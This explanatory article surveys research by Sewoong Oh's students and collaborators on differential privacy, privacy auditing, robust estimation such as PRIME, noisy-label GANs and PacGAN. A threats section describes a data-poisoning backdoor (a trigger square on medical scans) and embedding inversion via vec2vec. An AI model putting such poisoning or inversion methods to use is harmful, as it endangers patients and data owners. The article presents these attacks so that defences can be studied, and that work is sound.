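# Sewoong Oh's students and collaborators: their work on privacy, robustness and backdoors

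## The people in the group and the threats they studied

Sewoong Oh is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works on machine learning from unreliable or sensitive data. A machine learning system learns from examples, so mistakes in the examples carry over into the system, and a hostile contributor can plant bad ones. The trained system can also reveal facts about the people whose records were used to train it. Since the early 2010s, Oh and a changing group of students and co-authors have studied all of these problems, often with the same statistical tools.

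### Who worked with Oh

Oh finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 2011, spent eighteen months as a postdoc at MIT, joined the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in July 2012 and moved to the University of Washington in January 2019. His curriculum vitae (Oh, 2022) also lists work from his time at MIT with David Karger and Devavrat Shah on getting reliable answers from unreliable crowd workers, an early version of the label-error problem described below.

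The table follows the roster that Oh keeps on the group's website, with one addition, Weihao Kong, whom Oh does not list there.

| Person | Role | Dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kairouz | Doctoral student | PhD 2016 | Research scientist, Google |
| Giulia Fanti | Visiting student | 2014–2016 | Associate professor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Ashish Khetan | Doctoral student | PhD 2018 | Amazon |
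| Kiran Thekumparampil | Doctoral student | PhD 2022 | Amazon |
| Rishi Jha | Bachelor's and master's student | Until 2023 | Doctoral student, Cornell University |
| Xiyang Liu | Doctoral student | PhD 2024 | Microsoft AI |
| Raghav Somani | Doctoral student | PhD 2024 | D. E. Shaw, an investment firm |
| Gavin Brown | Postdoc | Until 2025 | Assistant professor, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Jonathan Hayase | Doctoral student | PhD 2026 | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin; Anthropic |
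| Weihao Kong | Co-author | At Washington from 2019 | Research scientist, Google |

Pramod Viswanath, Oh's colleague at Illinois, co-advised Kairouz. Oh, Viswanath and Kairouz proved the composition theorem, which gives the exact privacy loss from repeated releases. Khetan and Fanti worked with Oh and Zinan Lin on PacGAN, a 2018 method for making image generators produce more varied images.

Kong, by contrast, came to Washington in September 2019 as a postdoc working with Sham Kakade, and *Sham M. Kakade Group* lists Kong among former postdocs. Kong still co-wrote both main robustness papers of 2021. One, with Liu, Kakade and Oh, introduced PRIME, a method for estimating an average from data that is both private and partly corrupted. The other, with Hayase, Somani and Oh, introduced SPECTRE, a defence against backdoors.

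Several of these people now do related work elsewhere. Hayase co-wrote a 2025 paper on extracting training data from commercial language models, listed in the publication index ML Anthology's *Hayase, Jonathan*. Jha is now at Cornell, where Vitaly Shmatikov advises him, according to Microsoft's *Rishi Jha* page. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a stolen database of numerical text summaries can reveal what the texts were about. Kairouz writes in *Peter Kairouz* that he has been at Google since August 2018. He worked with Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, to build a system that reports what people use chatbots for while protecting each conversation (this is Daogao Liu, not Oh's student Xiyang Liu). Fanti worked with Charlie Hou and others on a 2025 method for fine-tuning language models with private data that stays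 spread across many owners. Kairouz has also continued to work with Oh. Google Research's *Peter Kairouz* page lists a 2026 paper on privacy for autonomous AI agents that includes both men among its many authors.

### Four threats to one dataset

Suppose a research hub pools 10,000 patient records from twenty clinics. Each record holds a blood-pressure reading, a chest scan and a label of "diseased" or "healthy". The hub trains a classifier on the scans and publishes some statistics. Similar arrangements exist. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mention systems that train on medical records from different hospitals in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

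Random label errors are the mildest threat. A tired radiologist ticks the wrong box, or a clerk miscopies a code, but no adversary chooses which patients are mislabeled. The effect of these errors depends on how often each true label is recorded as each possible label, and a table of those rates is called a confusion matrix. Suppose the clinics record 10% of diseased patients as healthy and 5% of healthy patients as diseased. If 2,000 patients have the disease and 8,000 don't, the hub will receive, on average, 1,800 correct "diseased" labels and 400 false ones, so nearly one in five of its positive labels will be wrong. But if the mistakes are independent from patient to patient, their combined effect is predictable, and a hub that has the matrix can correct the total.

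Corruption of a fraction α of the data is a much harsher threat. The adversary can see all 10,000 records and knows which algorithm the hub will run, then replaces a fraction α of the records with any values. The hub does not know which records are fake. With α = 0.05, there are 500 fakes. Absurd values would be easy to catch, so a careful adversary stays within the plausible range. If the average reading is 130 and the hub rejects anything above 200, replacing 500 average readings with readings of 200 raises the mean by 3.5 points, and each fake on its own looks like a reading from a sick patient.

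The adversary can also concentrate the damage. If 500 patients have a rare condition, a random 5% error rate spoils about 25 of their labels, whereas an adversary allowed the same overall error rate can spoil all 500. Kong argued that the problem becomes more pressing with the spread of federated learning, which trains one model across many separate data owners. Assuming that the adversary sees everyone else's records is deliberately pessimistic, since real saboteurs rarely do. The assumption is useful because an algorithm that withstands this adversary also withstands weaker ones and accidents, such as a miscalibrated monitor at one clinic.

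In a backdoor attack, the adversary wants the classifier to work normally almost all the time. For example, one clinic contributes 100 scans of diseased patients, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "healthy". The adversary controls only those records and doesn't need to see anyone else's, though it helps to know roughly what kind of model the hub will train. The classifier learns that the square means "healthy", but it still reads ordinary scans well, so the hub finds nothing wrong when it tests accuracy. Later the adversary adds the square to a new patient's scan, and the classifier misses the disease. In plain corruption, the adversary has no such control over inputs after training. The poisoned scans are only 1% of the data, which may be too few to affect any overall average noticeably.

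A hub can leak information about individuals even when every record is accurate and every contributor is honest. The adversary combines what the hub releases with outside knowledge. Suppose the hub reports 412 HIV-positive patients in March and 413 in April, and a neighbour knows that exactly one patient joined in between and none left. The neighbour now knows that this patient is HIV-positive. To be safe, privacy researchers assume an adversary who may know every record except one and has unlimited computing power, but who cannot see or influence the hub's random choices.

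Embeddings can also leak information, though they look harmless. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to capture a document's meaning, and organisations store embeddings in databases for search. Jha and colleagues assumed an attacker who steals such a database without the documents and without access to the model that produced it. Their method, vec2vec, translates the stolen embeddings into the space of a model that the attacker can run, and it learns to do this without matching pairs of embeddings. For text like its training data, the translated embedding was closest to the correct target, among roughly 8,000 candidates, at least 82% of the time for every pair of models they tried. The rate was lower for patient records, at 1% for one pair of models and 60% for another, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing. Hospitals therefore can't assume that their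 embeddings are anonymous, even though an attacker couldn't count on the method working against any particular hospital.

### Differential privacy

Removing names would not have stopped the neighbour, who did not use them. Liu and colleagues argue that instructing a language model to leave out personal details is not enough either. Clio, an earlier system for summarising chatbot use, does this and releases only large groups of conversations. The researchers say that this can work reasonably well, but that the protection depends on how a particular model behaves and that nobody can state exactly what it guarantees.

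Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure itself. Let a mechanism $M$ be any randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record, and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta .$$

The two datasets can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. The bound limits how well anyone who sees the output can tell whether the input was $x$ or $x'$, a description close to the one in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). If both parameters were zero, the output could not depend on the data. The term δ allows for rare failures and must be very small. A mechanism that published each patient's full record with probability 1/10,000 would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, and with 10,000 patients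 it would expose one on average.

Randomised response is the simplest mechanism that meets the definition. The hub asks each patient an awkward yes-or-no question, such as whether they have ever used illegal drugs. The patient tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient tosses again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The patient therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

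A patient whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and by symmetry it is also 3 for the answer "no". Setting $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ gives ε = ln 3, about 1.10, with δ = 0. Hearing an answer can therefore multiply the odds that someone assigns to the truth being yes or no by at most 3. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the patient had used drugs would raise that to 25% after hearing "yes", so the patient keeps a good deal of deniability but not secrecy.

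The hub can still estimate the overall rate. If a share $p$ of patients have used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is $\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{p}{2}$. If 3,000 of 10,000 answers are "yes", the hub estimates that $p$ = 10%, or 1,000 patients. The probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 form a confusion matrix, and the hub is correcting for label noise it requested. This noise makes the estimate less accurate, as the coin tosses alone give it a standard deviation of about 87 patients.

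If the patients trust the hub with their true answers, it can publish a far more accurate count by adding noise once, to the exact total. The amount of noise needed depends on the quantity's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one record can change it. For a count, Δ = 1. A standard choice is Laplace noise, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, with scale $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$. Changing one record shifts the true count by at most Δ, which changes the probability density of any published value by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. At ε = ln 3, the scale is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 1.3 patients, compared with 87 for randomised response.

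That difference comes from protecting people from the hub itself. Engineers at Google have instead tried to reduce how much people need to trust the hub. Daly and colleagues describe a system that trains models for the Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their data so that only a published program running in protected server hardware can decrypt it, and outside auditors can inspect how that program establishes its privacy guarantee. They acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

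Averages are harder to protect than counts. If a blood-pressure reading could be any number, one record could move the mean without limit, and no finite amount of noise would hide it. So the hub first clips readings to a range, say 80 to 200. One record then moves the mean by at most 120/10,000 = 0.012 points, and noise of about a hundredth of a point is enough. Liu and colleagues limit each person's influence on text summaries in a similar way. Their system, Urania, groups conversations by topic and takes at most five keywords from each conversation. It adds noise to the group sizes and keyword counts, skips groups whose noisy size is too small, and has a language model write each summary from only the most frequent keywords.

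There is no agreed safe value of ε, and deployed systems use very different values. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot at a total ε of at most 0.04. Leaving δ aside, this lets one conversation change the probability of any output by at most about 4%. According to Google Research, Mayfly, a Google system that estimates transport emissions from location data on more than 500 million devices, uses ε = 2 per device per week, which by the same calculation allows a change by a factor of up to about 7.4 ($e^2$). The first guarantee covers a single conversation, while the second covers a device's whole week of data. The hub would also have to choose what each guarantee covers. If it protects each visit at level ε with δ = 0, a patient with five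 visits has a weaker guarantee of 5ε.

The same arithmetic shows why a private statistic can still be corrupted. One record can move the clipped mean by at most 0.012 points, but an adversary with 500 records can move it by as much as 6 points, and adding noise of a hundredth of a point does not undo that shift.

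## Telling two distributions apart in privacy, generative models and noisy labels

It is hard to see from ε and δ alone how often a snoop would guess right. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, treated privacy as a limit on guessing. An observer sees an output and must decide which of two datasets produced it, where the datasets differ in one person's record. Suppose the question is whether a particular patient was in the data. A false alarm is a guess of "present" when the patient was absent, and a missed detection is a guess of "absent" when the patient was present. Let $P_{\mathrm{FA}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{MD}}$ be the probabilities of these errors. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when, for all such pairs of datasets and every rule for guessing,

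$$P_{\mathrm{FA}} + e^{\varepsilon} P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon} P_{\mathrm{FA}} + P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1-\delta .$$

In randomised response at ε = ln 3, each patient gives the true answer with probability 3/4, and the observer tries to tell a true "yes" from a true "no". If the observer believes every answer, both error rates are 1/4. Since 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1, both inequalities hold with equality, so no rule can get both rates below 1/4. The observer can eliminate false alarms by always guessing "no", but then misses every true "yes".

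The pairs of error rates that satisfy both inequalities form a region in the plane, called the privacy region. A mechanism meets the guarantee if every pair of error rates an observer can achieve lies inside this region. A smaller region means more privacy, because it excludes the pairs in which both error rates are low.

If a journalist summarises a table that the hub has released, the summary can't help an observer more than the table did, so its region lies inside the table's. This is the data processing inequality. The statistician David Blackwell proved a converse in 1953. If one mechanism's region lies inside another's for a given pair of datasets, then a randomised procedure can turn the second mechanism's output into an exact imitation of the first's without looking at the data again.

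### The exact cost of repeated releases

Blackwell's result limits how much an observer can learn when a hub answers many questions about the same people. Randomised response fills the entire region that (ε, 0)-privacy allows. For any two datasets that differ in one record, someone who sees only a randomised response can therefore imitate the output of any other ε-private mechanism. For positive δ, the same argument works with a variant that reveals the truth with probability δ. So an observer who sees $k$ outputs learns no more than one who sees $k$ randomised responses, even if the observer chose each question after reading the earlier answers. The rest of the proof consists of counting how many of the $k$ responses are "yes".

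The theorem states that $k$ releases, each (ε, δ)-private, together satisfy

$$\bigl((k-2i)\,\varepsilon,\; 1-(1-\delta)^k(1-\delta_i)\bigr)\text{-differential privacy}, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{i-1}\binom{k}{\ell}\bigl(e^{(k-\ell)\varepsilon}-e^{(k-2i+\ell)\varepsilon}\bigr)}{(1+e^{\varepsilon})^k},$$

for every whole number $i$ from 0 to $k/2$. All of these guarantees hold at once, and the true region is their overlap. Some mechanisms reach its boundary, so nobody can improve the theorem without knowing more about the mechanisms than their ε and δ.

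Suppose the hub asks a patient the same question three times, with fresh coin tosses each time, at ε = ln 3.

| "Yes" answers out of three | Probability if the truth is yes | Probability if the truth is no | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27/64 | 1/64 | 27 |
| 2 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 3 |
| 1 | 9/64 | 27/64 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/64 | 27/64 | 1/27 |

The largest ratio is 27, so the three answers together are (3 ln 3, 0)-private. They are also (ln 3, 0.375)-private, because three yeses is the only outcome whose ratio exceeds 3, and its larger probability exceeds 3 times its smaller one by 27/64 − 3 × 1/64 = 24/64 = 0.375. The formula gives the same number for $i = 1$.

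A δ of 0.375 would be useless as a promise to patients, but it still adds information about the region. Taken alone, the (3 ln 3, 0) guarantee would allow an observer to get both error rates down to 1/28 (3.6%). The (ln 3, 0.375) guarantee rules out getting both rates below 5/32 (15.6%), the rate an observer achieves by taking the majority of the three answers.

Earlier theorems gave only upper limits on the loss. The basic one adds everything up, giving $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$. In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan showed that by accepting an extra slack $\tilde\delta$, the hub can replace $k\varepsilon$ with

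$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\tilde\delta)},$$

which grows roughly with the square root of $k$ when ε is small. For the three answers above, with a slack of 0.375, this formula gives 9.3, which is worse than simple addition. It does better with many small releases. If the hub publishes 100 counts at ε = 0.1 each and accepts a total δ of one in a million, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, the 2010 bound gives 6.3 and the exact theorem gives about 4.8. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, found savings of 30–40% over the 2010 bound in their own comparisons. The hub could use such a saving to add less noise or answer more questions.

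The exact formula requires every release to have the same ε and δ. In that case only the number of "yes" responses matters, which leaves $k + 1$ cases. If the privacy levels differ, each subset of responses can carry a different weight, and 100 releases have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact answer is then #P-complete, so there is almost certainly no efficient method. They also found an efficient way to approximate the answer to any desired accuracy, which is enough for most practical purposes, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among statistics.

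Researchers have since relaxed other assumptions. An analyst may query several private systems at once and use answers from one to choose questions for another. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, showed that the optimal theorem still applies in this setting, though they could prove it only when each system has δ = 0. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, studied mechanisms that satisfy two or more (ε, δ) guarantees at the same time. Many mechanisms do, and using only one of the guarantees discards information. In their example, older bounds were close to the exact region after 3 releases but much too loose after 20. They also gave a faster exact method for a mix of two levels of ε with δ = 0.

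### The best way to randomise an answer

In local privacy, people randomise their own data before sending it, so they don't have to trust whoever collects it. In *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) asked which randomisation preserves the most useful information at a given privacy level ε. They proved that, for a wide class of measures of usefulness, at least one of the best mechanisms is always a "staircase" mechanism. For any output of such a mechanism, the probabilities that different true answers produce it take at most two values. If there are two, one is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other, which is the largest ratio the privacy rule allows.

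Amorino and Gloter (2026), in *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms*, explained why this works. Dividing the probabilities in any such list by the smallest one puts every entry between 1 and $e^{\varepsilon}$. The list is then a point in a box, so it is a weighted average of the box's corners, which are the staircase patterns. Every private mechanism is therefore a staircase mechanism followed by extra scrambling. For example, telling the truth 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question is the same as telling it 75% of the time and then flipping 30% of the answers. By the data processing inequality, the scrambling can't add information, and the staircase step already meets the privacy limit, so the hub can drop the scrambling without loss. Amorino and Gloter extended the argument to continuous data, such as blood-pressure readings.

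Finding the best staircase is harder. With 20 possible answers, the optimisation has $2^{20}$ variables, about a million. Kairouz and colleagues showed that when privacy is strong, it is best to divide the answers into two groups and report the group with noise, and that when privacy is weak, randomised response over all the answers is best. They also found that, in hypothesis testing, strong local privacy reduces a sample of $n$ people to an effective size of about $\varepsilon^2 n$. At ε = 0.1, the hub's 10,000 patients would give an effective sample of roughly 100. In *On the role of symmetry for staircase mechanisms in local differential privacy* (2026), Amorino and Gloter found that mechanisms which treat the two staircase values symmetrically lose almost nothing under strong privacy, while asymmetric ones do better as privacy is relaxed.

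### Auditing a privacy claim

Outsiders can also use the two inequalities to catch a false privacy claim. Suppose a company says that its training procedure is private at ε = ln 3, with negligible δ. An auditor trains many models, some with a specially designed record called a "canary" and some without it, and tries to tell them apart. If the auditor's false-alarm and missed-detection rates are both 10%, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the true ε is at least 2.2, twice the claimed value. Such audits are worthwhile because programmers easily make mistakes in privacy code, and several published algorithms have turned out to be less private than their inventors claimed. But an audit that finds no violation proves little, since a better canary might have exposed one.

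The main obstacle is computation, since each trial can require training a model from scratch and the uncertainty in the measured error rates falls only with the square root of the number of trials. In *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), a group at Google that included Kairouz and Oh, found a way to get many tests from each model. They compared models trained with $K$ canaries against models trained with $K - 1$, because comparing $K$ canaries against none would make the datasets differ in $K$ records, for which the privacy guarantee is far weaker. They drew all the canaries at random from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which one is missing, and a single model can serve for many tests.

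The tests on one model are not independent, so Pillutla and colleagues measured their correlation and adjusted the uncertainty. When they audited a simple mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to a sum, they needed 4 to 16 times fewer trials than the standard method, such as 4,096 instead of 65,536 to establish a lower bound of 0.85 on ε. The gains were smaller for small neural networks and linear models trained on clothing images and shopping records, averaging 2.3 times for one type of canary and 3.0 for another. Extra canaries also add randomness, which makes each one harder to detect, so beyond some point adding more is counterproductive.

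Training a large model even a few hundred times is infeasible. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, again with Oh, estimated the privacy loss during the single run that produces the model. They proved that their estimate is correct for the Gaussian mechanism. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that the lower bounds on ε from one-run audits still vary widely from run to run, even with carefully optimised canaries. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), existing methods lose information by reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, and using the full distribution of scores could make audits tighter.

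### PacGAN and missing variety

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Like the observer in a privacy test, the discriminator must decide which of two distributions a sample came from. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) used this parallel in *PacGAN* to study mode collapse, in which a generator makes convincing images but leaves out much of the variety in the real data.

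They defined mode collapse using only the distribution $P$ of real images and the distribution $Q$ of generated ones. Mode collapse occurs when some set $S$ of images is likely under $P$ but unlikely under $Q$, meaning $P(S) \ge b$ and $Q(S) \le a$ with $a$ well below $b$. For example, if a generator trained on animal photographs never draws a lizard, $S$ is the set of lizard pictures. Plotting all such pairs $(a, b)$ gives a region equivalent to the one in the privacy work, so Blackwell's theorem also applies here.

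A discriminator that sees one image at a time can overlook the problem. Suppose the real data is uniform on [0, 1]. Generator A is uniform on [0.2, 1]. Generator B covers the whole range, with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. For A, the gap is largest on [0, 0.2], where it is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. For B, it is largest on the lower half, where it is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The generators are equally good by this measure, although A misses a fifth of the data.

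If the discriminator instead receives two samples at a time, both real or both generated, the distance for A rises to 0.36, because at least one of two real samples falls below 0.2 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and samples from A never do. For B, the best test is whether at least one sample falls in the lower half, which has probability 0.75 for real pairs and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for generated ones, so the distance is only 0.24. With four samples, the distances are 0.59 for A and 0.34 for B. Training a generator to reduce this distance therefore penalizes A's fault more than B's.

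Lin and colleagues called this "packing". They widened the discriminator's input layer and left the rest of the network and the training settings unchanged. They tested it on stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced 78.9 of these on average. With samples packed in pairs, it produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. The packed discriminator had slightly more parameters, but in a separate experiment on synthetic data, changing the number of parameters made little difference.

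That improvement was large partly because the baseline was weak. Lin and colleagues noted that other researchers had got ordinary GANs to produce all 1,000 combinations by using a large enough discriminator. Packing also did not always recover every combination. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, packing four samples together raised the average from 78.5 to 667. The theory also assumes a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. GANs were the leading image generators in 2017, but diffusion models have since replaced them for most purposes, so the analysis remains more relevant than the benchmark results.

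### Learning from wrong labels

A conditional GAN generates images of a requested class, such as the digit 7. If many of the training labels are wrong, it learns to produce the wrong digits. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan, Lin and Oh, 2018) fixes this by also corrupting the labels of the generated images before they reach the discriminator, using the confusion matrix $C$, which it assumes is known. If the generator draws a 7 when asked for a 7, its images then have the same pattern of label errors as the real ones, so the generator does best by producing the requested class.

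Matching the corrupted data is useful only if it forces the clean data to match too. Let $\tilde P$ and $\tilde Q$ be the real and generated distributions after corruption. When $C$ has an inverse,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde P, \tilde Q) \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) \;\le\; \lVert C^{-1}\rVert_\infty \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde P, \tilde Q),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance and $\lVert C^{-1}\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of the inverse. The left-hand inequality is data processing again, since corrupting labels can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The right-hand one limits how much difference the noise can hide. For the hospital hub's label error rates of 10% and 5%, the factor is about 1.24. If 45% of the labels in each class were wrong, it would be 10, and a small mismatch in the noisy data could conceal a large one in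 the clean data.

At a 50% error rate, each label is a coin toss regardless of what the scan shows, so the matrix has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds. A generator that swapped diseased and healthy scans would produce the same noisy data as a correct one, so no method could tell them apart with any amount of data. The same problem arises with more than two classes if two diseases have the same probability of receiving each label.

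Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits after changing half the labels to a random wrong digit. With ten classes, the confusion matrix still has an inverse because the correct label remains by far the most common for each digit. Their generator produced the requested digit 99.4% of the time, according to a separate classifier, while an ordinary conditional GAN did so only about half the time. AmbientGAN, an earlier method that also corrupts generated data before the comparison, reached 85.7%. The gap between the two robust methods comes largely from the design of the discriminator, and the researchers proved that the guarantee can fail with an unsuitable design. A version that learned the confusion matrix during training did nearly as well on digits. On a harder set of colour photographs, it learned the matrix with its classes shuffled until the researchers started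 it from a matrix in which most labels were correct.

Khetan also worked with Zachary Lipton and Anima Anandkumar on training classifiers when each example has only one label, from a crowd worker of unknown reliability. Their method alternates between training a classifier and using its predictions to estimate each worker's error rates, which set each label's weight in the next round of training.

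## Estimating from data that is both private and corrupted

A differentially private average barely changes when one person's record changes. In *Robust and differentially private mean estimation*, which introduced PRIME, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) warned that this protects against poisoning only when each record holds few measurements. In one dimension, a fake record has to be an obvious outlier to do much damage. If 1% of readings are three standard deviations too high, the mean moves by only 0.03 standard deviations.

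Now suppose each record holds 10,000 independent measurements, each with variance 1. The squared deviations add up to about 10,000, so a typical record lies at distance 100 from the mean. The adversary replaces 1% of the records with points at distance 100, all in the same direction. These points are no farther from the mean than typical records, so clipping distant records doesn't stop them from moving the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1. In $d$ dimensions, corrupting a fraction $\alpha$ of the records this way moves the mean by $\alpha\sqrt{d}$. A good robust method has an error of about $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ in any dimension, which here is about 0.02, up to a constant.

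The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers one record at a time, as with the hub's clipped blood-pressure average. An adversary with 1% of 100 million records controls a million of them. When a million records change together, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 weakens to ε = 100,000, which permits almost any change in the output.

### Filtering out the fakes

The attack can be detected because the fakes raise the variance along their direction from 1 to about 100. Moving a fraction α of the records by a distance $s$ shifts the mean by $\alpha s$ and adds roughly $\alpha s^2$ to the variance. With α = 0.01, an adversary who wants to shift the mean by 0.1 must put the fakes 10 units away, which doubles the variance. Fakes only 2 units away are hard to notice because they add just 4% to the variance, but they shift the mean by only 0.02.

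The standard robust filter looks for this extra variance. In the version that Liu and colleagues started from, each round has four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data has the largest variance.
2. Score each record by its squared distance from the current mean along that direction.
3. Draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score.
4. Remove the records that score above the cutoff, provided they are also among the top 2α share of scores.

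The filter repeats this until no direction has too much variance, then returns the mean of the remaining records. The random cutoff ensures that, on average, each round removes more fakes than genuine records. In the example, every fake scores about 9,800 and genuine records almost never score above 50, so more than 99% of possible cutoffs remove all the fakes and nothing else. If an adversary scattered the fakes across many directions, the filter could need about $d$ rounds. SPECTRE, the backdoor defence, also relies on robust estimators.

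Kong and Oh worked on filtering before they combined it with privacy. In *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) studied many related prediction tasks, each with very little data. For example, thousands of clinics might each want to predict recovery times from $d$ measurements but have only a handful of patients. The clinics come in $k$ types, and clinics of the same type share a linear formula. The adversary can replace all the data from a fraction α of the clinics.

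Their method first uses the small clinics to find a $k$-dimensional space that contains all the formulas. It then groups the larger clinics within that space, assigns the small ones to those groups and refits each formula. Earlier filters discarded too many genuine points while finding the space, so Kong and colleagues added a second filter. Their algorithm sets aside the points with extreme scores and checks whether this changes the average score much. If it does, the algorithm draws a random cutoff and puts back the set-aside points below it. This raised the fraction of corrupted clinics the method can tolerate from order $1/k^8$ to order $1/k^4$. With ten types of clinic, and ignoring constants, that is one bad clinic in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. Finding the space takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, whereas general-purpose robust estimators needed $d^2$.

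For the grouping step, they used the sum-of-squares method, which replaces an intractable search with a solvable convex optimisation by relying only on inequalities that have a particular kind of algebraic proof. The larger clinics can then have as few as about $\log k$ patients each, where earlier work needed $\sqrt{k}$, but the method needs many more such clinics. The analysis also assumes Gaussian measurements.

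### PRIME

The standard filter is hard to make private because it passes a set of surviving records from each round to the next. Replacing one record can change the direction of largest variance or the highest score, and the filter then removes a different group of records. The next round starts from a different set, so the differences can grow. Liu and colleagues considered adding noise to the final mean, but nobody could work out how much would be enough.

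PRIME releases only noisy statistics of the surviving set, such as its mean and the directions in which it varies too much. For each new statistic, the algorithm in effect reruns the earlier rounds on the original data, using the noisy values it has already released. Because those values are now fixed, whether a record survives depends only on the record itself. Two datasets that differ in one record will therefore still differ in at most one after any number of rounds, so ordinary noise is enough for each release.

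Each release still uses up some privacy. A simple version of the algorithm needs about $d$ rounds, partly because it checks one direction at a time. PRIME scores records along all directions at once, giving more weight to directions where the variance is too high. It also uses a private histogram of the scores to choose a cutoff that reduces the total score by a fixed proportion. These changes cut the number of data accesses from order $d$ to order $(\log d)^2$. For 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the number falls from 10,000 to about 85.

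The table compares the number of records needed for an error close to α when the data has known covariance and is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The last column uses $d$ = 10,000, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Records needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust but not private, efficient | $d/\alpha^2$ | 100 million |
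| Private but not robust, efficient | $d/\alpha^2 + d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ | 110 million |
| PRIME, efficient | $d/\alpha^2 + d^{3/2}\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ | 1.1 billion |
| Private and robust, exponential time | $d/\alpha^2 + (d+\sqrt{d}\log(1/\delta))/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ | 110 million |
| Lower bound for any private method | $d/\alpha^2 + d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ | 110 million |

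Liu and colleagues concluded from their exponential-time method that there is "no extra statistical cost" to being both private and robust. The lower bound on the number of records applies even to private methods that don't try to resist corruption, and their method nearly matches it. So a hub with enough data for a private estimate also has enough for one that is private and robust. The result doesn't cover running time, though, and one step of the method can take time exponential in the number of records, which is infeasible for 100 million of them. PRIME is efficient, but the privacy term in the number of records it needs is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. That factor comes from finding directions of large variance privately, and in 2021 nobody knew whether an efficient method could avoid it.

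Their experiments supported the theory, though two of the three used ε = 20, which lets one record change a probability by a factor of about 485 million. With a million records and 5% corruption, PRIME's error stayed flat as the dimension grew, while the error of an ordinary private mean grew steadily. The third experiment varied ε, with ten dimensions and 10% corruption, and PRIME's error did not start to rise until ε fell to around 0.05, a meaningful level of privacy. All three set δ at 0.01, which is far too large for a million records. When the noise dominates, the researchers recommend collecting more data or skipping the filtering.

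### Resilience and HPTR

The exponential-time method relies on resilience, the property that deleting a limited share of a dataset's points moves its mean only a little. For a Gaussian with variance 1, deleting the highest 1% of points in any direction moves the mean by about 0.027. In the poisoned dataset above, deleting the 1% that are fake moves the mean by 1. Researchers in robust statistics had long used resilience to bound the damage from corruption. In *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*, Liu, Kong and Oh (2021) showed that resilience also limits sensitivity, and used this to build a general method, High-dimensional Propose-Test-Release (HPTR).

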